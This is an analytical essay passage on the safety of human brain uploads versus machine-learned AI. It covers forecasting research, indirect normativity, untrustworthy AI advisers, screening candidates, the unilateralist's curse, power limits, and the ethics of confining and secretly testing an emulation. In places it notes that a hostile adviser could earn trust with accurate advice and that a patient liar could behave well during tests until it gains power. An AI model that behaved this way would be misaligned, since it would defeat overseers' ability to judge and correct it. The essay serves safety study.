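An upload could cause a catastrophe by accident even if its values never changed. The usual reply is that it would see further ahead than the person it came from, because it could become more able, think for much longer or get better advice. Researchers have measured how much each of these helps people and AI systems forecast the next few months, but claims about longer-range forecasts rest mostly on argument.

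### What made the best forecasters better

In 2011 IARPA, an agency that funds research for American intelligence services, began a tournament in which five university groups competed to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the tournament. More than 2,000 volunteers answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and volunteers could change their answers until a question closed.

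The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams that shared news and criticised one another's reasoning. Some volunteers, also chosen at random, received 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. After the first year, they took the five most accurate people from each of twelve groups, called these 60 "superforecasters" and put them in teams together.

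The table gives average Brier scores in the second year. This version of the score runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). Someone who answered "50 percent" to every yes-or-no question would score 0.5.

| | Forecasts made in a question's first week | Forecasts made in its last week |
|---|---|---|
| **Alone, no training** | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| **Alone, trained** | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| **In a team, no training** | 0.38 | 0.16 |
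| **In a team, trained** | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| **Superforecasters** | 0.25 | 0.07 |

In the first week, training improved the scores of people working alone by about 9 percent, and joining a team improved them by about 17 percent. Superforecasters did 38 percent better than the other trained teams. Their scores didn't slip back towards the average in the second year, as we would expect if they had been lucky in the first.

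It is hard to say how much of this advantage came from ability, because the superforecasters also worked with other superforecasters and made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 on ordinary teams. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* ranks the factors associated with accuracy and puts intelligence fifth, behind past accuracy, frequent updating, time spent deliberating and teamwork. An upload could easily put in the effort, since its copies could update a forecast all day. But the copies would make a poorer team than twelve strangers, who would draw on different sources of information.

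Even the best forecasters could not foresee some events. One question was whether there would be a deadly clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20 percent, the historical rate of such clashes, and lowered their estimate as months passed without one. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than untrained people working alone.

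### More time to think

Untrained people working alone scored 0.26 in the last week of a question, almost the same as superforecasters scored in the first week. So the superforecasters' skill improved forecasts about as much as a few months of news did. An upload running at 1,000 times human speed would get the skill but would still have to wait for the news, living through about 280 years while a typical question in the tournament was open.

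AI forecasters also depend heavily on fresh information. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting website Metaculus, describes a live test in which one AI system's Brier score became 3.6 times as bad when its makers stopped it from searching for news. More computation seems to help too. In a contest in autumn 2025, prize-winning programs typically called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 for the others. But the winners used those calls for research and criticism as well as forecasting, and their makers may simply have been more careful.

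Thinking again about the same facts helps people less than getting a second person's opinion. In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people to guess facts such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them to guess again, either immediately or three weeks later. Averaging a person's first guess with an immediate second one helped about a tenth as much as averaging it with a stranger's guess. After three weeks, a second guess helped about a third as much as a stranger's, perhaps because people had forgotten their first answer. An upload could imitate the delay by restoring a copy of itself saved before it had made up its mind, but that copy would have the same education and blind spots.

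These were quick guesses about trivia, and a century of research is very different from a second guess. A mathematician can spend ten years proving a result that seemed hopeless at first. Long thought should help most when the facts are already available and the hard part is connecting them.

### Reflecting before acting

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, proposes defining an AI's goal as whatever a simulated person would settle on after unlimited time to reflect. Programmers would first make a mathematical model of one person's brain. They would then specify a simulated environment where she could think for as long as she needed, with a powerful computer to help her. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a description of how to work out the right values instead of a list of them.

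*Indirect decision theory* states the general idea as a formula for the value of a possible world, w:

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealised process of reflection

The AI would then choose the action with the highest expected U. It would only need to estimate the simulation's result, not run it, much as a widower can act on what his wife would have wanted.

Although Christiano didn't consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, he claimed that it was, as far as he knew, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction. Others doubted even that. One asked how clever the person would have to be, since a village fool would presumably fail. Another said that anyone planning to have simulated researchers solve the problem might as well solve it now, and compared the scheme to fighting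 global warming by building a city on the moon where people would work on the issue.

This is safer for uploads because the simulated person reflects before her conclusions have any power. If she talks herself into something stupid in year 50, nobody gets hurt, and she can change her mind in year 60. She also has no patients dying while she thinks, so she isn't under the same pressure as the upload that was considering the mosquito release. The protection ends when the AI acts on her conclusion. By then her values may have drifted or she may have gone mad without anyone noticing, and the AI may not be able to undo what it does.

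Reflection would also improve her values more than her foresight. Suppose she decides, after 500 years, that cheap power is good and warheads built in garages are bad. Somebody still has to notice that a particular generator could be turned into a warhead. Christiano's scheme gives that job to the AI, so the scheme works only if the AI can predict the results of its actions very well.

### How good AI advisers have become

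An upload could ask an AI for forecasts too, and AI systems have recently become much better at making them. A team of Metaculus's best human forecasters beat a team of the best AI programs in each of four quarterly contests between mid-2024 and mid-2025, though chance could explain one of the wins. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still rated humans ahead and projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

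AI may have matched superforecasters sooner. ForecastBench is an ongoing test of AI forecasters, with half its questions from published statistics and half from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system scored better than the superforecasters on the market questions. On September 5th, according to the Hindustan Times, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The developer of the winning AI had spent less than 150 hours working on it.

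Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The superforecasters' results on ForecastBench date from 2024, when they worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Teamwork and frequent updating were two of the things that had made them good forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human results age, and plans to collect new ones this autumn.

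The test may also be unfair to AI because it compares a single AI's forecast with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters. Crowds usually beat individuals, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out.

A worse problem is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price on some questions, and they can do well by copying it. Good Judgment notes that one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) looked for forecasters that had improved on those prices. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August, including the human groups, and none had reliably done so. An upload that had just invented something would have no price to copy, because nobody would have bet on the invention's side effects.

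Astral Codex Ten reports that the best forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. This summer they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of math problems, before the end of the year. One explanation is that good forecasters start from how often things happened in the past, which works badly when the world is changing fast. This weakness matters even more for uploads, because a powerful upload would probably create such a world.

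Even so, these AI advisers would help a kind upload avoid many mistakes that its original would have made. In Telling the Future, a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies estimates that an AI can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week.

### Asking the question and checking the answer

The writer Scott Alexander tried one of these systems for *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and he asked how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system read websites, sent parts of the problem to several helper programs, and gave a probability of 7 percent after five minutes. Its explanation was that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that people might not bother with a daily nasal spray. The answer was sensible, but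 Alexander hadn't asked what else would happen if people stopped catching colds.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth returned to his fusion generator example and considered the obvious fix of asking the AI which questions to ask. A reader suggested a broader question, such as whether it was a good idea to share the plans at all. AI companies are working on something similar. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, told Hürriyet Daily News that the most advanced models can now formulate their own questions about the future. Shevlane is describing his own industry, but AI can easily list possible dangers, and a long list would very likely have included the bomb.

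Wentworth answers that good advice may be impossible to check. He imagines a medieval lord whose enemy in war knows how to make gunpowder. The lord sees his enemy pile dung on a cloth over a hole, run water through it, and mix what comes out with coal and brimstone. One AI tells the lord that the powder will explode. Another tells him that the ceremony lets his enemy see faraway places and look for gaps in the castle's defences. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to tell which is right, and listening to the two AIs argue won't help him much. He could test the first AI's recipe, but then he would be mixing explosives in his own yard on the advice of an AI he doesn't know whether to trust.

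Consulting experts doesn't fully solve this, because people who know little or nothing about a subject have trouble telling good experts from bad ones. Wentworth gives software engineering as an example.

An upload would be in a much better position than the lord. It could send a copy of itself to study chemistry for ten subjective years, which would take less than four days at 1,000 times human speed, and it would have unusually good reasons to trust that copy's honesty. It could also judge advisers by their results without understanding their reasons. If the lord had first asked both AIs to predict twenty small things, such as which wells would run dry, he would have had some idea which one to believe about the powder.

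Both methods fail in the cases that matter most. The copy can't learn from ten years of reading what chemists haven't discovered. Track records are useful for questions about next month, but an adviser that is right about a thousand wells may be wrong about a machine unlike anything in its experience. A hostile adviser might also give accurate advice about the wells to earn trust. Wentworth added in the discussion that a single piece of malicious advice could do permanent damage.

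### When foresight catches up

More ability and better advice would also give an upload more to be careful about. If it has released ten new technologies, any two of which might be dangerous together, it has 45 pairs to check. With 1,000 technologies, it has 499,500. That is about 11,000 times as many pairs, so a hundred times as many inspectors would not keep up. Most pairs need no checking, since a new paint and a new violin, for example, are unlikely to be dangerous together, but the upload would have to know which pairs it could ignore.

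Some systems also resist prediction however clever the forecaster is. Weather forecasts are no better than chance beyond about 15 days. If an error of size e doubles every T years, and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches m, then the forecast is reliable for:

H = T × log₂(m ÷ e)

If a forecast's error doubles every T years, halving the initial error makes the forecast useful for T more years, whatever the initial error was. Suppose an upload knows the state of an economy to within 1 percent, the error doubles every two years, and the upload's plan stops making sense when the error reaches 32 percent. Since 32 is 2⁵, the forecast remains useful for 2 × 5 = 10 years. If the upload halves its initial error to 0.5 percent, the forecast remains useful for 12 years.

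When measurements have independent random errors, the error in their average shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as much data. Extending a forecast from ten years to twenty requires halving the error five times, which takes 4⁵, or 1,024, times as much data. Extending it from ten years to thirty takes about a million times as much.

An action's reach is the number of years it keeps having large effects that nobody can undo. In this simple model, an upload has enough foresight when its forecasts hold for at least as long as its actions' reach. The table compares two uploads that gather data equally fast. The first starts with too much reach and gains one more year of it with every step, while the second starts with very little reach but doubles it with every step.

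| Data, compared with the start | Forecast is reliable for | Reach of the first upload | Reach of the second upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10 years | 13 years | 4 years |
| 4× | 12 years | 14 years | 8 years |
| 16× | 14 years | 15 years | 16 years |
| 64× | 16 years | 16 years | 32 years |
| 256× | 18 years | 17 years | 64 years |

The first upload's foresight catches up with its reach once it has 64 times the data. The second upload looks safe at the start, but two steps later its reach exceeds its foresight. More generally, an upload whose foresight falls short of its reach can catch up only if its reach grows by less than T years, on average, each time its error halves.

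In some respects, the model makes prediction look harder than it is. T varies enormously. For example, errors in forecasts of the inner planets' orbits take millions of years to grow large, so astronomers can predict where Mars will be in the year 3000. A sensible upload would favour projects with similarly predictable results. Many disasters also don't depend on small details. CFCs would have damaged the ozone layer whatever the weather did. Greater intelligence would help most with dangers like this, where much of the difficulty is in thinking to look for them.

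The model is too optimistic in another respect. Publishing a dangerous design immediately creates risks that last for centuries, and no amount of data would make a detailed forecast reliable for that long. The upload would have to rely on recognising the type of danger.

### Testing whether foresight keeps pace

Existing forecasting tournaments can't settle whether greater intelligence would bring enough foresight, because they measure accuracy on questions someone else wrote, mostly about the near future. Better tests would start by giving an upload the same facts but different amounts of time to think, to find out when extra thought stops helping.

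Researchers could test whether an upload can predict the effects of its own actions. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute is trying this on AI with Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to see what the change caused. The real world is more complicated, but if an upload couldn't predict the effects of its actions in a game, there would be little reason to trust it to run a country.

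Long-range foresight is harder to test without waiting for the outcomes. Astral Codex Ten's ideal experiment is to remove all knowledge of recent events from an AI and ask it to forecast them, but it is difficult to keep the answers out. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported performing about as well as superforecasters on questions that had already been settled, but also found that 1.65 percent of its search results revealed information from after the forecast date. Telling a model to pretend not to know what happened doesn't work well.

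The same method could test whether a forecaster notices dangers unprompted. Researchers could take an AI trained only on writing from before 1930, give it descriptions of CFCs and a hundred inventions that turned out to be harmless, and ask it to plan a factory for each. It would pass if it raised the right dangers without objecting to everything. An upload of a living person would remember the ozone hole, so researchers would have to test it on unpublished designs with flaws that only they knew about.

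The researchers would have to repeat all this as the upload's power grew. If the upload overlooks a serious danger in 1 percent of its projects, it will miss ten in 1,000 projects and 100 in 10,000. To do no more harm with ten times as many projects of the same size, it would have to cut that rate to 0.1 percent. If the projects also grew larger, the rate would have to fall further.

A falling rate of oversights would be good evidence that foresight was keeping pace with ordinary harms, but much weaker evidence about very rare ones. If an upload gets through n independent trials without a disaster, researchers can be 95 percent confident that its risk per trial is below about 3 ÷ n. To show with the same confidence that the risk is below one in a million, they would need about three million such trials, each realistic enough that the upload could have caused a disaster.

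## Choosing the people, running many of them and limiting their power

No practical number of trials could show that a powerful upload's risk of disaster is tiny, so whoever ran one would need other safeguards. Choosing kind people guards against bad values. Running many different people guards against one of them making a mistake or going bad. Limiting what uploads can do keeps their mistakes small enough for others to undo.

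### Whom to upload first

In *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy looked for lessons in how institutions had chosen astronauts, Supreme Court justices and DNA donors. They would accept only volunteers aged 21 to 65 with no serious brain injury, no conviction for violent crime and no diagnosis of certain mental disorders. They would exclude researchers on the project and their relatives, who might feel pressured to apply. Their ideal candidate would be charitable, averse to conflict, and more interested in other people's welfare than in power or tradition.

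The project would advertise worldwide and screen out anyone who was clearly unsuitable. The rest would take personality tests, which Feygin and colleagues would make a little long and tedious to deter half-hearted applicants. The remaining candidates would live with one another and the researchers for as long as the project could afford, so that the researchers could see how they behaved day to day and the candidates had time to change their minds.

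Some of these criteria are questionable. The list of disorders includes schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, which are not signs of cruelty. Someone who avoids conflict may fail to stop a fellow upload from doing something rash.

### What personality tests can detect

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) studied how to keep cruel people out of power. They focus on four overlapping traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for gain), narcissism, psychopathy (callousness without guilt) and sadism. They think dictators such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao had these traits to an extreme degree. They consider it crucial to screen the first people to be uploaded, who could have enormous influence over what followed.

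Most existing tests are interviews or questionnaires, and a clever candidate can lie in both. Much of the research on psychopaths has also been done in prisons, which leaves out those who were never caught. A widely used checklist counts impulsiveness and angry outbursts as well as cruelty and lack of guilt. Althaus and Baumann worry more about cruel people with good self-control, who would score lower on that checklist. Such people are seldom convicted of crimes and have no reason to see a therapist, so excluding candidates with a criminal record or a diagnosis would miss many of the most dangerous.

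Researchers could also question former spouses, colleagues and neighbours, as governments do before granting a top-secret security clearance. Their accounts are harder to fake, though a candidate may have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might one day reveal pleasure at another person's pain, but scientists would have to develop the test on diagnosed psychopaths, who may not resemble undiagnosed ones.

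Living with the candidates would help in judging them, but experienced judges of character have made terrible mistakes. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he didn't think he himself was wrong to trust Stalin.

A project that needed only a few people could partly make up for a poor test by being very strict. Suppose that 1 percent of volunteers are malevolent, and that a strict test rejects 90 percent of them along with 30 percent of everyone else. About 0.14 percent of those who pass would be malevolent. Rejecting so many decent people is unfair to them but does little harm to the project.

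But uploading offers a kind of immortality and perhaps great power, so malevolent people may be especially keen to volunteer. If they are ten times as likely to apply, they will make up 1.4 percent of those who pass. If half of them can also fake their way through the test, the figure rises to 6.7 percent.

### Why selecting for kindness is not enough

Even a perfect test for malevolence would not stop a kind upload from publishing the plans for the fusion generator. Althaus and Baumann themselves think that many of the world's biggest problems come mostly from incompetence, irrationality, indifference and failures to coordinate.

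If kindness and foresight are unrelated, the kindest of a million volunteers will probably have about average foresight. A project could select for both, but it would soon run short of candidates. Only one person in 10,000 would be in the top 1 percent for both, or ten out of 100,000 volunteers.

One of Feygin and colleagues' criteria does bear on foresight. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's distinction between solving problems and finding them, and would give priority to people good at finding them, because that skill would be hard to program. Wentworth's inventor could solve the problem of cheap power but didn't find the problem of the bomb. It is less clear how to test for this skill, since forecasting tournaments give contestants the questions. Selection also can't produce more foresight than the best candidate has, and that may be too little for an upload's power.

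### Many people instead of one

Several people might catch one another's mistakes where one person's judgement falls short. Feygin and colleagues would prefer to upload a whole team of AI safety researchers at once, to reduce the danger from any one going rogue. Other supporters of uploading would start with more than ten people and eventually offer it to everyone. If a few turned out to be cruel, the others could band together and enforce rules, as people do now.

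This would restore one of today's protections, that nobody is vastly more powerful than everyone else. It would also make selection less critical, although a larger team is more likely to include somebody dangerous. If 6.7 percent of the people who pass the test are malevolent, a team of 20 has a 75 percent chance of including at least one.

The others could restrain that person only if they noticed in time and were strong enough to act. An upload that started running at 1,000 times human speed a week before its colleagues would have a head start of 19 subjective years. Dearnaley warns in *3. Uploading* that raising your own IQ to 1,000 won't protect you from a tyrant who has raised his to 10,000. Team members would therefore have to start together, improve at about the same rate and be able to see what the others were doing.

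### The unilateralist's curse

Even if everyone on the team is kind, adding people can make a catastrophe more likely. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups in which any member can act without the others' agreement. All the members want what is best for everybody, but their estimates of what an action would do contain random errors. The action goes ahead if even one member thinks it is a good idea, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic member. In a larger group, that member's estimate is likely to be further from the truth.

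Bostrom and colleagues give the historical example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859. Many other people could have done so and hadn't. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues also mention gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population and could stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria. If 20 uploads could each release such mosquitoes, one of them could go ahead even if the other 19 decided against it.

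If each of N people has a chance, p, of mistaking a harmful act for a good one, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose there are 20 uploads and p is 5 percent. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. The chance that at least one mistakenly acts is therefore 64 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single upload.

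If the uploads can act only when a majority agrees, at least 11 of the 20 have to make the same mistake. The chance of that is about one in two billion.

These results don't hold if the 20 uploads are copies of one person who all make the same mistakes. The risk is then 5 percent whether they vote or not. Real teams would fall somewhere in between, because people with different lives still share a culture, a state of scientific knowledge and the same kind of brain. Suppose that 1 percent of harmful acts have a danger that none of the 20 can see. On the rest, the uploads make independent errors, and each upload is still wrong 5 percent of the time overall.

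| | Any upload can act alone | A majority must agree |
|---|---|---|
| **20 people with independent errors** | 64% | About one in two billion |
| **20 people who share a blind spot 1% of the time** | 57% | 1% |
| **20 copies who always err together** | 5% | 5% |

The middle row is probably the most realistic. Voting removes nearly all the risk from individual errors but none from errors that everybody makes. Twenty kind chemists voting in 1930 would very likely have approved CFCs, since nobody had yet thought to ask where the gas ended up. A project would protect better against such errors by adding people with different knowledge and methods than by adding more people of the same kind.

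Requiring more than a majority can block good acts. If all 20 had to agree, and each had a 5 percent chance of mistaking a good act for a harmful one, they would block 64 percent of good acts. Bostrom and colleagues count this as the same curse in reverse, and cite vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example.

### Restraint without a vote

Sometimes people can't hold a vote, perhaps because describing the idea to the voters would reveal a dangerous secret. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each person should then ask how good the action would be if everyone else had judged it to be bad. In their model, the true values of possible actions vary about as much as people's errors in estimating them. Someone deciding alone should act whenever their estimate is above zero. If two people could act, each should do so only if their estimate is above 0.54 times the size of a typical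 error, and if four people could, only if it is above the full size of a typical error.

A simpler rule is to imagine how the others would vote and go along with the result. People can follow it without changing their opinions, or in the paper's words, "comply in action, defy in thought." *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that agents who allow for their own fallibility suffer much less from the curse than those who don't.

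A kind upload might well follow such a rule if it recognised that the situation called for it. It would also need to know roughly how many others could act and how they think, which would be difficult if those others were changing at 1,000 times human speed. A malevolent upload would ignore the rule.

People who defied the majority have also done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, presumably against the judgement of most people with access to them. They concede it is not at all clear that following their principle would have made history go better. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites that concession in defence of people who act alone.

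The objection is a good argument against telling everyone to conform. It is much weaker for uploads with great power, because the mavericks of the past could rarely do anything the rest of the world could not survive. A sensible rule would let uploads publish unpopular opinions while forbidding them to release the mosquitoes.

### Limits on power

Limits on an upload's power can reduce harm, whether it comes from malice, ignorance or a shared blind spot. One of the simplest is a cap on speed. If an upload made one decision each subjective day that carried a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, slowing it from 1,000 times human speed to human speed would cut the risk in its first calendar year from 31 percent to 0.04 percent. Friends and critics could also keep up with it, but its operators would lose most of the extra work they had hoped for.

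Operators could also extend an upload's power gradually. They would start with tasks where other people could repair the worst likely mistake, and let outsiders decide when to give it more power. Where possible, the upload would take reversible steps first. For example, before making a permanent change to wild mosquitoes, it might release some with a change designed to die out within a few generations.

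Extending an upload's power gradually is a good way to expose carelessness, which shows up in small tasks as well as large ones. It is worse at exposing a patient liar, who would behave well until he had enough power to stop pretending. Even with gradual extension, a published design can't be taken back, so somebody would have to check designs before the upload shared them.

Laws could require that check. Scientists have sometimes accepted similar restraint without any law. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, and they did so until a conference at Asilomar agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975. But the microbiologists had roughly equal power and could talk to one another at the same speed. National laws also leave a gap, because the country most optimistic about a project can allow it even if all the others forbid it.

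Dearnaley has proposed rules for a democracy that includes uploads. An upload would inherit the vote of the person it came from, and would share that one vote with any copies and with the original person, if still alive. Without this rule, a candidate could win an election by making a million copies of himself the day before.

This would protect elections, but a million copies with one vote between them could still invent a weapon or buy up an industry. Dearnaley would therefore also ban or attach conditions to most of the advantages of being software, except harmless ones such as keeping a backup. An upload that wanted to run faster might have to give up its mental privacy or accept changes that made it less selfish. To enforce these rules, he wants a legal system run by aligned AI at least twice as intelligent as the cleverest upload. His plan is therefore no use to people who want uploads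 because they don't know how to align AI.

Limits also give power to the people who enforce them. Whoever can pause, edit or delete an upload can probably force it to work for them, and a company that controlled a thousand fast engineers might become too powerful to stop. Dearnaley thinks modern societies have to treat people fairly because the disaffected can do so much damage. One of his readers doubted that this would protect uploads, since the operators could switch off the troublemakers. The operators would need checks on their own power, such as courts and inspectors they did not appoint.

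### Rivals who accept fewer limits

Any limit that slows an upload down gives an advantage to competitors who don't impose it. Suppose a careful project starts out eight times as capable as a reckless one. If the careful project doubles its abilities every year and the reckless one every six months, the reckless project will catch up in three years.

Rivals might also abandon parts of human nature. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a workshop at which Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and founded organisations concerned with AI safety, wondered whether sacrificing part of an emulation's humanity might give it some other advantage and let it pull ahead. A company might, for example, give its emulations a working memory that held a million items instead of about seven. Faithful uploads of kind people would then have to change themselves too or fall behind.

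Careful projects could still win if governments outlawed reckless ones, or if the careful ones controlled most of the computers. Both would require broad agreement before the projects start competing. A single project can keep strict limits without being overtaken only while it is far ahead, and it may not know how far ahead it is.

### Whether safeguards would wrong the upload

Applying many of these safeguards to an innocent person would be plainly wrong. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, make this argument with the story of Emma, an emulation that a company builds from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. By the end, Emma is almost certainly conscious and has at least the mental abilities of an ordinary adult.

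The company confines Emma to a secure laboratory and monitors her thoughts. It repeatedly tricks her into believing that she has escaped, to see whether she will copy herself or attack anyone. When she makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. It also lets her abilities grow only in small steps and reverses any gain that exceeds the limit. Bradley and Saad argue that the company wrongs her in at least ten ways, including by deceiving, brainwashing, confining and stunting her.

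The company can't easily plead self-defence, since it created the danger by building her. Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating such a mind, and that developers should wait until they have solved these problems. They don't claim that it is impossible to make such a mind safe in an ethical way.

Unlike Emma, who never agreed to any of this, an upload might remember volunteering. Volunteers could consent even to being deceived, as people do in some psychology experiments. But Feygin and colleagues ask whether a contract that only the original had signed would bind the upload, and whether it would be ethical to switch the upload off if it refused to continue. A person can't fully understand in advance what a century in a simulation would be like. Real consent would have to include a right to withdraw, but an upload that could withdraw from its safeguards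 at any time would not be under much control.

The objection applies much less to some limits than to others. Nobody has a right to change the world's climate alone, so forbidding an upload to do so doesn't wrong it, just as a constitution doesn't wrong a president by limiting the president's power. Erasing an upload's memories because of an opinion it held would be a serious wrong. A project that took the objection seriously would rely more on limiting what an upload could do to others and less on rewriting its mind. It would also lose secret tests, which are some of its best, because an upload that knows about a test can behave well until the test ends.

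Mistreating uploads could be dangerous as well as wrong. Even a kind person might lose her goodwill towards her operators if she learned that they had deceived her for a thousand years.

### Uploads, machine-learned AI or neither

No combination of these safeguards would make uploads completely safe, so the decision depends on the alternatives. Both sides of the Effective Altruism Forum debate ranked a moratorium on advanced AI first, uploads second and machine-learned superintelligence last. One side wanted research on uploading to continue during the campaign for a moratorium, in case the campaign failed.

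Dearnaley ranks uploads last. He thinks engineers have a better chance of building a selfless AI than of making a human selfless and then persuading every other upload to accept the same treatment. The forum ranking seems more plausible if nobody knows how to align AI, because a kind person at least starts out caring about others. If alignment turns out to be fairly easy, Dearnaley may be right.

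Someone could prefer a finished upload to a machine-learned superintelligence and still think that people shouldn't try to build uploads. Critics of emulation research argue that it would do harm long before it succeeded. Scientists will be able to reproduce parts of the brain before a whole person, and may learn to copy the methods by which the brain learns and reasons. AI companies could use these methods to make their own systems more powerful, without copying whatever makes people kind. On this view, research that solves between 5 and 95 percent of the problem makes the world more dangerous, and most projects that make any progress will end in that range.

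A rough calculation shows how this could outweigh the benefits. Suppose a research programme has a 10 percent chance of producing safe uploads, which would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by 20 percentage points. It also has a 60 percent chance of producing only partial results, which would raise the risk by 5 points. The expected change in risk is:

(0.6 × 5) − (0.1 × 20) = 3 − 2 = 1 percentage point

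The programme makes a catastrophe slightly more likely, even though the benefit of success would be four times the harm of a partial result. If the chance of success were 20 percent, the programme would reduce the risk by 1 percentage point. Nobody knows any of these numbers well enough to settle the matter with this calculation.

At the workshop that Wiley describes, Randal Koene, who founded the host organisation, raised the same worry about helping AI. He and Anders Sandberg concluded that emulation research would not necessarily help AI much, because engineers might copy the behaviour of individual neurons without understanding how the whole brain thinks. The critics reply that pure copying won't work in practice, because researchers will have to fill the gaps in a scan by studying how parts of the brain function or by using machine learning. Using machine learning this way would also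 weaken the case for safety, since the result would be only partly a person.

The critics admit that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, which they attribute to how little neuroscientists yet understand. They also accept that some work, such as mapping the brain's wiring without studying how it learns, may do more good than harm. AI has advanced very quickly without much help from brain research, so partial emulations may add less danger than the critics fear.

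Uploading is hard to treat as a substitute for a moratorium because of the timing. Even on Schons's optimistic estimate, the first human emulation won't arrive until the late 2040s, and AI companies hope to build superintelligence much sooner. Unless something slows the companies down, uploads will probably arrive too late to replace machine-learned superintelligence. A moratorium could provide the time, and if it covered partial emulations, it could also stop companies from exploiting them. In Bradley and Saad's story, governments ban AI models above a certain level after a series of disasters, but the company that builds Emma stays within the ban because its models don't score higher than the permitted ones on the relevant benchmarks.
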